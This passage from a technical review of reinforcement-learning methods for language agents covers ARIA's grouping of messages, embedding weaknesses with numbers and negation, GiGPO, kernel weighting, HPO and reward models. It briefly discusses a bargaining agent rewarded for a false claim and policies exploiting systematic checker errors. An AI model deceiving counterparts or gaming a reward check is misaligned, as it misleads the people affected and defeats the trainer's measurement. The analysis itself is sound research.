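| 1 | 1,000 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 500 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 4.1 |
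| 16 | about 62 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 48.7 |

Five groups work best here, and about ten would work best with 10,000 games, so the best number depends on the amount of data as well as on the game. Real embeddings don't sort messages by their chance of winning, so the first term would shrink more slowly in practice.

### Why standard scores favoured two groups

Yang and colleagues first tried three standard measures of clustering quality on messages from the negotiation game. One of them, the silhouette coefficient, compares a message's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other group, $b$:

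$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The four messages in the earlier clustering example have embeddings 0, 1, 5 and 7. With the groups {0, 1} and {5, 7}, the message at 0 has $a = 1$ and $b = 6$, so its score is 0.83. The average over all four is 0.72. Splitting 5 from 7 lowers the average to 0.39, because a message alone in its group scores 0 by convention.

The other two measures, the Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin indices, also reward compact groups that lie far apart. When Yang and colleagues rescaled and averaged the three measures, two groups scored best. They attributed this to the high similarity of the messages, which hid finer distinctions that matter in the game.

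None of these formulas includes rewards. Even if the message at 5 always won and the one at 7 always lost, the silhouette coefficient would still be higher with both in the same group.

### SplitScore

Yang and colleagues therefore measure how much the reward estimates change when one more group splits. For $N$ recorded messages, with $\tilde R_i^{(k)}$ as the estimate for message $i$ when there are $k$ groups,

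$$\text{SplitScore}(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| \tilde R_i^{(k+1)} - \tilde R_i^{(k)} \right|$$

In the example with ten opening messages, a single group gives every message a reward estimate of 0.4. Splitting it into conceding and firm messages changes the estimate to 0.6 for the conceding messages and 0.2 for the firm ones. Both estimates move by 0.2, so the split's score is 0.2.

ARIA uses the smallest $k$ for which the score is below 0.01 at $k$ and at each of the next ten values. Checking later values is useful because the score can rise again, for example when one split separates a few odd messages and the next divides a large group.

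If a split affects $n$ of the $N$ messages, the score can be at most $n/N$, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues use this bound to show that the score must eventually become small, since later splits usually affect fewer messages. But the score then becomes small whether or not the grouping is good. Suppose a group of 100 messages, out of 10,000, contains 50 that always win and 50 that always lose. Separating them changes each estimate by 0.5, yet the score is only 0.005, which is below the threshold.

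Messages that are already alone in their group also keep the score low, because further splits can't change their estimates. In the earlier example with ten groups, nearly every message from the third turn on was alone in its group, so SplitScore would mostly reflect the first two turns.

A high score doesn't prove that a split is useful either. If ten messages each have a 50 percent chance of winning, randomly dividing them into two groups of five changes the estimates by 0.12 on average, through luck alone.

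A trainer could avoid both problems by calculating the group averages from half of the games and testing how well they predict the results of the other half. Splitting a group over differences that are only due to chance would make these predictions worse.

### Three thresholds compared

Yang and colleagues trained the agent for one round with each of three thresholds. The table shows the percentage of games won.

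| Threshold | Groups in bargaining | Groups in negotiation | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 43.86 | 38.02 |
| 0.01 | not reported | not reported | 53.15 | 45.79 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 46.63 | 35.77 |

The middle threshold outperformed the others by 6.5 to 10 points. This fits the expected trade-off and also tests the standard clustering scores. In negotiation, those scores were best with two groups, but the agent using two groups did no better than the untrained model, whose win rate was 38.31 percent.

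The result for 0.001 is harder to interpret because both games have the same round number of groups, which suggests that the search may have reached an upper limit instead of satisfying the stopping rule. The group counts for 0.01 are missing but must lie between those in the other two rows, which is a wide range.

Changing the threshold affects ARIA's win rate by more than its first-round lead over step-wise DPO, which was 3 to 3.5 points. With either of the other thresholds, ARIA would have fallen behind step-wise DPO in both games. Yang and colleagues give these win rates as their reason for using 0.01 throughout, so they appear to have chosen the threshold on the same kind of games as they used for the final comparison. This favours ARIA unless the other methods were tuned similarly. A fairer test would choose the threshold on one set of games and measure the win rate on another.

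### Offers that differ only in their numbers

Choosing the right number of groups does not help if the groups combine messages that should be separate. In bargaining, the most important part of a message is often a number, and embeddings represent numbers poorly.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions about finance. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number. A question might ask who owns over 15 percent of a company, with one answer saying Alice owns 20 percent and the other saying she owns 5 percent. A model passed if its embedding of the question was closer to the correct answer. Across all the number formats tested, the models were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

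One of the 13 was text-embedding-3-small, the model ARIA uses. It scored 52.7 percent on the original questions and 54.0 percent on a version with two-digit numbers, which matter most when dividing 100 dollars. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the first result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

This test is somewhat harder than what ARIA needs. It requires a model to represent "over 15 percent" correctly, whereas grouping only requires the embeddings of different offers to be far apart. In a second experiment, which is closer to ARIA's task, Deng and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to embed 1,000 sentences that differed only in the size of a shareholding, from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had a similarity close to 1, the maximum, and the numbers were easier to tell apart when embedded without the sentence. An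 agent's offer usually comes with a sentence or two of argument, which could likewise make the amounts harder to distinguish.

In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) gave 24 models short phrases such as "3 meters", without surrounding text, and checked whether the distances between embeddings followed the distances between the quantities. The models ranked 68 percent of pairs correctly, against 50 percent for guessing, and the best model reached 75 percent. In two widely used models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Opitz and Michail conclude that similarity depends strongly on shared characters. Embeddings may therefore fail to separate "60–40" from "40–60", which contain the same characters in a different order.

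Merging two offers can create an error where there was no noise to remove. Suppose Alice makes an offer in the first round, before the money has lost any value, and Bob accepts. Bob always loses if the split gives him 40 dollars and Alice 60, and always wins if the amounts are reversed. Accepting ends the game and the rules determine the result, so a single game shows the exact reward for accepting each offer. If ARIA groups the offers together and they are equally common, both acceptances get a reward of 0.5.

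A simple program could prevent this by reading the amount from each offer and allowing only messages with similar amounts into the same group. The embedding would then have to compare only the arguments.

### Accepting and refusing

"I accept" and "I can't accept" pose a similar problem. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and added a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. Cao then used ten embedding models to compare the first sentence's distance from its partner with its distance from its negation.

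| How people rated the pair | First sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner |
|---|---|
| Dissimilar | 99.27% |
| Roughly similar | 51.57% |
| Very similar | about 23% |

On average, then, these models treat a sentence and its negation as roughly similar.

Word choice explains part of this. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, notes that people usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. Frias tested a safety check that compares the embeddings of an instruction before and after rewriting and flags the rewrite if their similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. One turned an instruction to withhold a study drug into one to administer it, with a similarity of 0.96. Changing a quantity, or weakening "must" to "should", was even harder to detect than negation.

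Embeddings did better when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. For the best two models, a paraphrase scored higher than a reversal 79 to 90 percent of the time. So some embeddings do contain the difference, although the test sets had only ten pairs of each kind. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) likewise found that only some models could tell a negated sentence from one altered without changing its meaning.

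Negation may even be one of the easier cases. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) changed one element of an English sentence and tested whether 14 models still placed the original closer to its translation than the altered version. The models detected negation most reliably. They were less reliable on antonyms and swapped roles, as when "I get 60 and you get 40" becomes "you get 60 and I get 40". In one of the three datasets, accuracy was 16 percent lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. The test depends on how well a model handles other languages, so its results apply only indirectly to English games.

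ARIA's algorithm builds groups from relative distances, not from a fixed cutoff like the check that Frias studied, and more groups give it more chances to separate acceptances from refusals. But the tree that GPT-4o described for bargaining first divides decisions into those with reasons and those without. Acceptances and refusals may separate further down, but with only four groups, as at the threshold of 0.1, they may well stay together.

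### False statements in winning groups

Even a correct grouping by intention can reward the wrong messages. In the printed bargaining game, Bob told Alice that inflation made a 60–40 split better for her than it looked, when it actually made any share worth less to her. He wanted to hurry her into a deal, and an honest message that delay costs her money would have the same aim. If both messages are in one group, ARIA gives them the same reward.

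Plain REINFORCE would also reward Bob's false statement after a win. Averaging can improve the incentive or worsen it. Suppose an agent wins 60 percent of the games in which it urges a quick deal, but 80 percent when it does so with a certain false claim and only 10 percent when it does so with an insult. Without averaging, the agent learns over many games to prefer the false claim and avoid the insult. With averaging, both messages get a reward of 0.6, so the agent has no reason to prefer the false claim or avoid the insult.

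Neither method can discourage lying in itself, because the game rewards only winning. A trainer who cares about honesty needs a separate check that finds false or abusive messages and lowers their reward after the averaging.

Training on results causes the same problem in mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, studied a small model trained with GRPO. For each of 126 problems, they selected the correct solutions that were most and least like the model's other correct solutions. Annotators who didn't know which was which found unresolved errors or insufficient support for the answer in 22 percent of the most typical solutions and 35 percent of the least typical. Similarity to other correct solutions is therefore a weak sign of quality.

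### Common and rare strategies

Averaging preserves variety in wording, since every message in a group gets the same weight, but it does not protect rare intentions. Suppose an agent concedes in 900 of 1,000 openings and wins half of those games. It holds firm in the other 100 and wins 60 percent of them. The conceding messages have a total weight of 450 and the firm ones 60. If the model can set the probabilities freely, as in the earlier example, firm openings rise from 10 percent to only 11.8 percent after a round of training, even though they win more often. The totals would be the same without averaging.

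*Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in GRPO. Attempts that share many phrases and have the same advantage produce similar gradients, so common patterns dominate the update. The paper's method drops near-duplicates before the update and reduces the number of attempts when many are redundant. On geometry problems with images, training ran about twice as fast, and average accuracy on other visual reasoning tests rose by about 1.6 percent.

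Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use groups to favour rare strategies directly. A large language model reads all attempts at a problem and groups them by approach. For example, it puts two solutions that use the quadratic formula together, however differently they are written, and keeps a solution by factoring apart. Each attempt's advantage $z$ is then divided by a power of its group's size $f$:

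$$\frac{z}{f^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 1$, five correct solutions by the quadratic formula together count as much as one correct solution by factoring. With $\alpha = 0$, the method is ordinary GRPO.

The score is how often at least one of $k$ attempts was correct, averaged over all $k$ from 1 to 64. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.160, compared with 0.116 after ordinary training and 0.131 before training. On medical cases the gain over ordinary training was tiny, from 0.560 to 0.564.

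Other results suggest the opposite. Son and colleagues gave correct solutions a bonus for resembling the model's other attempts. Over three training runs, the bonus raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 51.6 to 53.4 percent for their smaller model and from 74.7 to 76.1 percent for a larger one. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs. In a separate check of 100 problems, 18 percent of the correct solutions from models trained with the bonus had unresolved errors, compared with 32 percent under GRPO and 37 percent under a method that favours unusual solutions.

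The two findings are compatible because a solution can be unusual for different reasons. Hu and colleagues reward approaches that a language model judges to be rare. Son and colleagues measure similarity by embeddings and shared words, so a solution can also look unusual because it contains a mistake.

Rewarding rarity would be riskier in bargaining than in mathematics, because a rare opening that wins once may have been lucky, whereas a correct solution stays correct. Suppose the baseline is 0.4. An opening tried once, with a win, has an advantage of 0.6, while one tried 500 times with 250 wins has an average advantage of 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the single game would count six times as much as the other 500 together. Trying rare openings more often before changing their weight would be safer.

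### Possible repairs

Yang and colleagues name two limits of their grouping. It depends on the quality of the embeddings, and it assumes that intentions are discrete and well separated. A message such as "I can pay 109, but otherwise I'll buy from someone else" is both a concession and a threat, but ARIA has to put it in one group. Yang and colleagues suggest soft membership, which would let such a message count partly towards each. In HPO, Jiang and colleagues go further and replace the groups with a smooth measure of similarity.

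A trainer can also adapt the embeddings. Cao gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations, which makes the embeddings more sensitive to negation without retraining the model. Reweighting helps less with numbers. When Opitz and Michail trained a simple model to reweight the dimensions for comparing quantities, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose only from 67 to 68 percent.

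A language model can also assign the labels, as in Hu and colleagues' work. It can follow instructions to keep acceptances, refusals and different amounts apart. But Hu and colleagues have it sort only eight attempts at a time, and 1,000 games contain thousands of messages. So a trainer would probably have to give it a fixed list of intentions, which might omit a strategy that the agent discovers later. The labels also need testing on new material. Frias tried a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Its score for distinguishing faithful rewrites from ones that change the meaning fell from 0.83 on the first set of texts to 0.53 on a separately written set, where guessing gives 0.5.

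The groups may also need to change during training. An agent that has learned to concede early may start using several kinds of concession, and a single group for all of them would then hide differences the agent still has to learn. ARIA can form new groups from the games of each new round. Within a round, the groups and their averages stay fixed, even though the model changes with every update.

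## Sharing evidence by similarity instead of fixed groups

ARIA shares results equally among messages in the same group and shares nothing between groups, even when two messages lie just on either side of a boundary. A trainer can be stricter and pool results only from identical situations, or more flexible and weight each result in proportion to its similarity.

### Counting only exact repeats

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduce GiGPO in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. The method has an agent attempt the same task eight times and finds situations that recur exactly, such as the same page of search results in a simulated online shop. It then compares what the agent did next each time.

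Suppose the agent opens the wrong product in step 2, returns to the results page, opens the right product in step 4 and buys it in step 5. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" on the same results page and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.95, the three choices have returns of 0.86, 0.95 and 0. Their average is 0.60, so their advantages before any rescaling are 0.25, 0.35 and −0.60. Opening the wrong product gets a lower advantage than opening the right one, but it is still positive because the agent recovered from the mistake. GiGPO adds these step-level advantages to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt.

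This works well where situations recur. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate in the ALFWorld household simulator rose from 77.6 percent under GRPO to 90.8 percent, and in the shop from 66.1 to 75.2 percent. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35 percent of the groups contained only one step. A step alone in its group gets a step-level advantage of zero because its return equals the group's average.

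In bargaining, almost every step after the opening would be in a group by itself, since the other player also writes free text. GiGPO then gives the same result as GRPO. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest matching situations by their embeddings. *STAPO* (2026) and *Back to the Definition* (2026) match free text this way and keep exact matching for situations that the environment describes in a fixed format.

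*BiPACE* instead compares the hidden states of the model under training, which are the numbers it computes internally from a prompt. In ALFWorld, this lowered the share of steps without a partner from 34 to 17 percent early in training and from 21 to 14 percent near the end. BiPACE also averages the returns of identical actions within a group and, unlike ARIA, subtracts the average of the whole group as a baseline. If the conceding and firm messages from the earlier ten-game example counted as two actions, subtracting this baseline from ARIA's averages would give them $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ and $0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$.

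However, BiPACE treats two actions as identical only if their commands match or, when there is no separate command, if their first eight tokens match, so paraphrases usually remain separate actions. Its success rate in ALFWorld was 97.1 percent, compared with the 90.8 percent reported for GiGPO, but the BiPACE figure is an average of each run's best score during training.

### Turning distance into weight

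A kernel is a function that converts the distance between two messages into a weight. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$K(a, a_i) = e^{-d(a,\,a_i)^2 / 2h^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the embeddings and $h$, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls. The reward estimate for message $a$ is then a weighted average of all observed returns $R_i$:

$$\hat q(a) = \frac{\sum_i K(a, a_i)\, R_i}{\sum_i K(a, a_i)}$$

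The table shows the estimate for the message at 0 if the four messages from the clustering example, with embeddings 0, 1, 5 and 7, had rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The last column gives the number of equally weighted results whose average would be as noisy as the estimate.

| Bandwidth | Weights of the four results | Estimate | Effective number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
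| 1 | 1, 0.61, 0, 0 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1, 0.98, 0.61, 0.38 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| very large | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 |

The bandwidth does the same job as the number of groups, and a wide kernel acts like a few large groups.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, use such weights to calculate a baseline for each step. They compare situations from different attempts at the same task and give each a weight proportional to $e^{\text{similarity}/0.1}$. A situation with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5. In ALFWorld, their 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 89.5 percent for GiGPO. Part of this gain may come from a second change, which adjusts the advantage of whole attempts to the difficulty of the task.

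By their formula, soft weights only slightly reduce the problem of steps without a partner, though they write that the weights eliminate it. The weighted average includes the step's own return, with a similarity of 1. If the other seven attempts each have a similarity of 0.5, the step's own return gets 95.5 percent of the weight. Subtracting this baseline leaves only 4.5 percent of the difference between the step's return and the average return of the others. Their similarity measure counts shared words, with more weight on rare ones, so it also misses paraphrases with few words in common.

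Kernels can also pool results over time. *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's current results on a question with its results on the same question from earlier in training. This pooling introduces bias because the model changes during training, not because of differences in meaning.

### What recommender systems learned from old logs

Researchers had already used embeddings and kernels to learn from the logs of recommender systems, which record what an old system showed each user and whether the user clicked. To estimate how well a new system would do, the standard method multiplies each logged reward by the new system's probability of showing that item divided by the old system's. The same ratio corrects for reusing old games.

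Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, found that the squared error of this method grew more than 300-fold when the number of actions rose from 10 to 5,000 with the same amount of data. A large action space does cause noise in this setting, because the weights can become very large.

They calculate the weights for features of the actions, such as a film's genre, instead of for the actions themselves. In a small example with three actions, the largest weight falls from 4 to 1.5. The old system had never tried one of the three actions, but it had tried others with the same features, so the log still contains useful evidence about it.

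The estimate is unbiased if the features capture everything about an action that affects the reward. Otherwise, the bias grows with the differences in reward between actions that share features, and with the differences between the old and new systems. Saito and Joachims suggest leaving out less relevant features, which adds some bias but can reduce the total error. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes the features from a network trained to predict rewards, so they reflect what matters for the reward. Such features would suit bargaining better than a general-purpose embedding.

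*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies a kernel to sentences. The system chooses one of 1,000 keywords as a prompt for a language model, which writes a film description for a particular user. If the user likes the description, every keyword that could have led to a similar description gets some credit.

They prove that a narrower kernel reduces the bias and a wider one reduces the variance. The bias arises mainly when similar sentences earn different rewards and the old and new systems favour different sentences among them. In simulations, a Gaussian kernel was less sensitive to the choice of bandwidth than a uniform one, which gives every sentence within a fixed distance the same weight.

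With 1,000 possible prompts, their method did better with 500 logged examples than the alternatives did with 8,000. But in this simulation the expected reward was a linear function of the sentence's embedding, so sentences with similar embeddings had similar rewards by design. In a test with film descriptions, which used ordinary embeddings from a language model, the method's average improvement over descriptions written without a keyword was about five times as large as that of the other methods. The rewards in that test came from a model trained on film ratings, not from real users.

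### Hindsight Policy Optimization

Jiang and colleagues bring this idea to the training of language agents. Their method, HPO, compares what the agent does in general with what it does in successful episodes. It works as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task.
2. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, converts each situation, together with the message the agent sent in it, into one list of numbers.
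3. HPO forms two distributions of these points, one from all attempts and one from successful attempts only. The second is the "hindsight distribution".
4. It calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions and derives a value for every point.
5. It turns these values into step-level advantages and mixes them with GRPO's advantages.

Online HPO takes the successes from the current attempts. Offline HPO uses a fixed set of correct attempts that the model produced before training.

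The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the ten-game example, half of all messages concede and half hold firm. Among the four winning messages, 75 percent concede and 25 percent hold firm. If the two kinds are 1 apart and all wordings of the same kind lie at the same point, turning the first distribution into the second requires moving 25 percent of the probability a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.25.

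There is a second way to calculate the same number. Give every point $x$ a value $v(x)$, and require that the values of two points never differ by more than the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is the largest possible gap between the average value of the successful points and the average value of all points:

$$W_1 = \max_{v}\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[v]\big), \qquad |v(x) - v(y)| \le d(x, y)$$

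In the example, the best $v$ gives conceding messages a value of 1 and firm ones a value of 0. The gap is $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$, which matches the work needed to move the earth. Mathematicians call the best $v$ the Kantorovich potential, or dual function. Its value is high where successful behaviour is concentrated, and two messages with nearly the same embedding must have nearly the same value, even if one led to a win and the other to a loss.

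### Mixing the two advantages

HPO subtracts the average from these values and divides by their standard deviation, which gives the step-level advantage $A_S$. GRPO's advantage $A_E$ comes from the final rewards of the attempts in the same way. The training signal is

$$\hat A = \frac{A_E + \omega\, A_S}{1 + \omega}$$

The main experiments use $\omega = 0.5$, so GRPO's advantage has two thirds of the weight and the step-level advantage has one third.

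In one printed episode, the agent had to say which institution displays a bone-carved casket. It ran a sensible search but gave the wrong answer. The search had a step-level advantage of 1.20 and the answer −0.574. Suppose two of the eight attempts at this question succeeded. GRPO alone would give both messages in the failed attempt an advantage of −0.58. In the mixture, the answer still gets −0.58, but the search gets 0.02, so the update barely changes the search's probability.

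The method can also find mistakes in successful attempts. In another printed episode, the agent correctly compared the dates of two documentaries, but its first answer had an invalid format, so it had to try again. GRPO gave all four messages an advantage of 1.29. PPO, which uses a critic, gave them between 0.68 and 0.82, with the invalid answer lowest. In HPO, the step-level advantage was −0.47 for the invalid answer and between 0.22 and 0.42 for the others.

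### The variance bound

Jiang and colleagues prove that the variance of the dual function is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{4}$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two embedded points. The values of two points can't differ by more than their distance, so all values lie in an interval of length $D$. The variance of numbers in such an interval is highest when half of them lie at each end, which gives $D^2/4$.

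Jiang and colleagues contrast this with the ordinary policy gradient, which, up to a constant, weights each message by a point-wise ratio, the message's share of the successful distribution divided by its share of the full distribution. In the ten-game example, the ratio is $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$ for conceding and $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ for holding firm. They write that the variance of this ratio can be arbitrarily large, and they use this to explain why training is unstable in large action spaces.

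A formula from their own appendix leads to a different explanation. Let $Q$ be the probability of success after a given message, and let $Z$ be the average of $Q$ over all the agent's messages, roughly its success rate. The ratio then equals $Q/Z$. Because $Q$ lies between 0 and 1, $Q^2$ is never larger than $Q$, so the average of $Q^2$ is at most $Z$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{Q}{Z}\right) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2] - Z^2}{Z^2} \le \frac{Z - Z^2}{Z^2} = \frac{1-Z}{Z}$$

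The limit is 1 at a success rate of 50 percent, 9 at 10 percent and 99 at 1 percent. Rare success can therefore make the variance very large, but the limit does not depend directly on the number of possible messages. An agent with two commands and a 1 percent success rate can have a far more variable ratio than one with $10^{102}$ sentences that wins half its games.

Much of the contrast also comes from the choice of scale. Jiang and colleagues note that $Z$ is a constant, so it doesn't change the direction of the gradient. Multiplying the ratio by $Z$ gives $Q$, whose variance is at most 1/4 by the same argument about intervals. Rare success still makes learning hard, because the signal shrinks with $Z$.

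The bound has little effect on the training signal because HPO divides the dual function by its standard deviation, so the step-level advantage has a variance of 1 regardless of $D$.

### A bounded signal can be wrong

As with group averages, low variance does not guarantee accuracy. HPO's values are informative, but their size does not measure how much better one message is than another.

Suppose two openings are equally good, and the agent tries each in 50 games. By luck, one wins 21 times and the other 19. The first makes up 52.5 percent of the successful openings, so the optimal transport plan moves a little mass towards it. The dual function still gives the two openings values that differ by the full distance between them. After rescaling, their step-level advantages are 1 and −1. They would be the same if the first opening had won 30 times and the second 10. Group averages would give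 advantages of ±0.02 in the first case and ±0.20 in the second.

With many points, too, if the optimal plan moves earth from one point to another, their values differ by exactly the distance between them. The size of the step-level advantage therefore depends on the geometry of the embeddings, and only GRPO's part of the mixture reflects how often an attempt succeeds. If the embeddings place "60–40" and "40–60" close together, the two offers must get similar values, even if their payoffs are very different.

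The situation itself is another source of bias. A message sent after a useful search may resemble successful episodes because of the search rather than anything the message adds. HPO subtracts one average for all situations, so it doesn't remove this advantage. Jiang and colleagues criticize GRPO's fixed baseline for much the same reason.

Rewarding similarity to success can also reward steps that make no progress. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated observations and retries may closely resemble steps from a successful attempt. Its method gives credit only for matches that lie further along the successful attempt than any earlier match. HPO has no such rule, but it has some protection because steps that failed attempts often repeat are more common among all points than among successful ones, which tends to lower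 their value.

### Search and crafting results

Jiang and colleagues tested HPO on two tasks. In the first, the agent answered questions using a search engine, in at most four turns. The second was TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft in which the agent crafts objects in at most 30 turns. Both models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives scores in percent, and the question-answering average covers seven question sets.

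| Method | Search, 3B | Search, 7B | TextCraft, 3B | TextCraft, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.9 | 17.0 | 14 | 42 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 40.5 | 76 | 89 |
| GRPO | 34.7 | 39.5 | 81 | 87 |
| Online HPO | 37.5 | 44.1 | 84 | 93 |
| Offline HPO | 39.2 | 43.9 | 86 | 93 |

HPO scored higher than both PPO and GRPO in every column. The search results are averages of three training runs. For the smaller model, offline HPO's lead of 4.5 points over GRPO is more than four times its standard error. For the larger model, the lead of 4.4 points is only about twice its standard error, mainly because GRPO's results varied widely between runs. The paper doesn't give the variation between runs for TextCraft.

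Jiang and colleagues write that the gains were especially pronounced on questions that require several searches, but this isn't consistently true in percentage points. Offline HPO led GRPO on these questions by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 3.8 with the larger one, compared with 4.6 and 5.2 on simpler questions. The gains are larger only as a proportion of GRPO's scores, which are lower on the harder questions.

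The extra computation is small. Calculating the step-level advantages took about two seconds per training step, or 0.8 percent of the total time.

The comparison with offline HPO is not entirely fair to GRPO, because offline HPO also has eight correct attempts for each training question. Collecting these can take many tries. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model answered 6.4 and 7.6 percent of questions correctly in the final test on the two sets that the training questions came from. At those rates, finding eight correct attempts would take more than 100 tries per question. Online HPO doesn't have this extra data, so its leads over GRPO of 2.8 and 4.6 points in search are better evidence for the method itself.

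The stored attempts do clearly help with sparse rewards. When all eight new attempts at a question fail, GRPO and online HPO have nothing to learn from, but offline HPO can still reward steps that resemble the stored successes. This does not make the rewards less noisy.

Jiang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on step-level advantages alone, without using the outcomes of its new attempts. The reward rose steadily, and the final model was only slightly worse than one trained with outcomes. Outcomes still mattered indirectly, since someone had to check which of the stored attempts were correct. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a model trained only to imitate those attempts, which would show how much the Wasserstein distance adds.

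With a larger mixing weight $\omega$, training was more stable and the reward rose faster at first but ended slightly lower, as one would expect from a biased signal with little noise. A trainer could start with a large weight and reduce it over time, although Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

They saved each model every 50 steps, tested the saved versions and reported the best test result, which makes the scores somewhat too high. This doesn't necessarily favour HPO, because choosing the best version also hides the sudden collapses they observed with GRPO.

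The comparison omits GiGPO, so the results do not show whether smooth similarity works better than exact matching. TextCraft would have been a good test because many of its commands follow fixed recipes and situations can recur. HPO's gains on TextCraft also suggest that it can help agents that don't write free text. Neither task involves an opponent whose reaction depends on wording.

Finally, Jiang and colleagues checked whether the step-level advantages depend on the embedding model. They recalculated the advantages for 256 samples with a larger model from the same family and with a small model of a different design. They measured how well the step rankings agreed using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They report p-values below $10^{-211}$ but not the correlations.

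A tiny p-value shows that the agreement is not due to chance, but even weak agreement produces one if there are enough steps. For the small model, the reported p-value corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.65 if the samples are 256 attempts of four steps each, but only about 0.23 if they are 256 questions with eight such attempts each. Even strong agreement would not prove that the rankings are right, since different embedding models can mishandle numbers and negation in the same way.

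## Learned reward models, critics and repeated trials

Groups and kernels share results between messages using a similarity measure that the trainer chooses in advance. A trainer can instead have a network learn from the results which messages should get similar scores, or avoid sharing by playing on several times from the same message.

### How a reward model pools results

Let $r_\phi(x, y)$ be the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to message $y$ after conversation $x$. If every recorded message has a return $R$, training can simply lower the squared error $(r_\phi(x, y) - R)^2$. If people can say only which of two messages is better, training uses comparisons. For a better message $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, the usual loss is

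$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into the predicted probability that $y_w$ is better. If $y_w$ scores 1.2 and the other response scores 0.2, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss is 1.31. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the probability or the loss, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

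A reward model pools results without forming groups. In the earlier example, three of five conceding messages and one of five firm ones won. A model that saw only whether a message concedes would minimize its squared error by predicting 0.6 and 0.2, which are ARIA's group averages. With more features, the pooling becomes finer. Suppose a linear model has $d$ features and learns from $n$ results with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of its predictions for those messages is, on average,

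$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 20 features and 1,000 games, this equals the variance of an average over 50 games. A large language model has enough parameters to memorize every result, in which case it would return the same noisy zeros and ones. The trainer therefore has to check the model's predictions on games it was not trained on.

### Errors that do not average out

A lucky win makes a bad offer look good, but results from further games with similar offers tend to correct the estimate. More samples don't correct a consistent error in a fixed reward model. If the model rates every message that opens politely 0.1 too high, the average over 1,000 such messages is also 0.1 too high.

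*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the response is truly good, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad responses and wrongly rejects 20 percent of good ones, at random. Good responses earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but good responses still earn more. A policy can learn to produce the format that triggers a systematic error, but it cannot learn to cause random errors. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors could slow training, stop it from improving further or make it collapse, depending on their type.

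Luck in the training data can turn into a systematic error. Suppose the data contain 100 rare styles of opening, each used in ten games and each with a true win rate of 30 percent. The chance that at least one style wins seven or more of its ten games is 66 percent. If one does, a reward model that fits these results will score it above a common style that wins 60 percent of the time. Training will then move the agent towards the rare style, and only new games can reveal the mistake.

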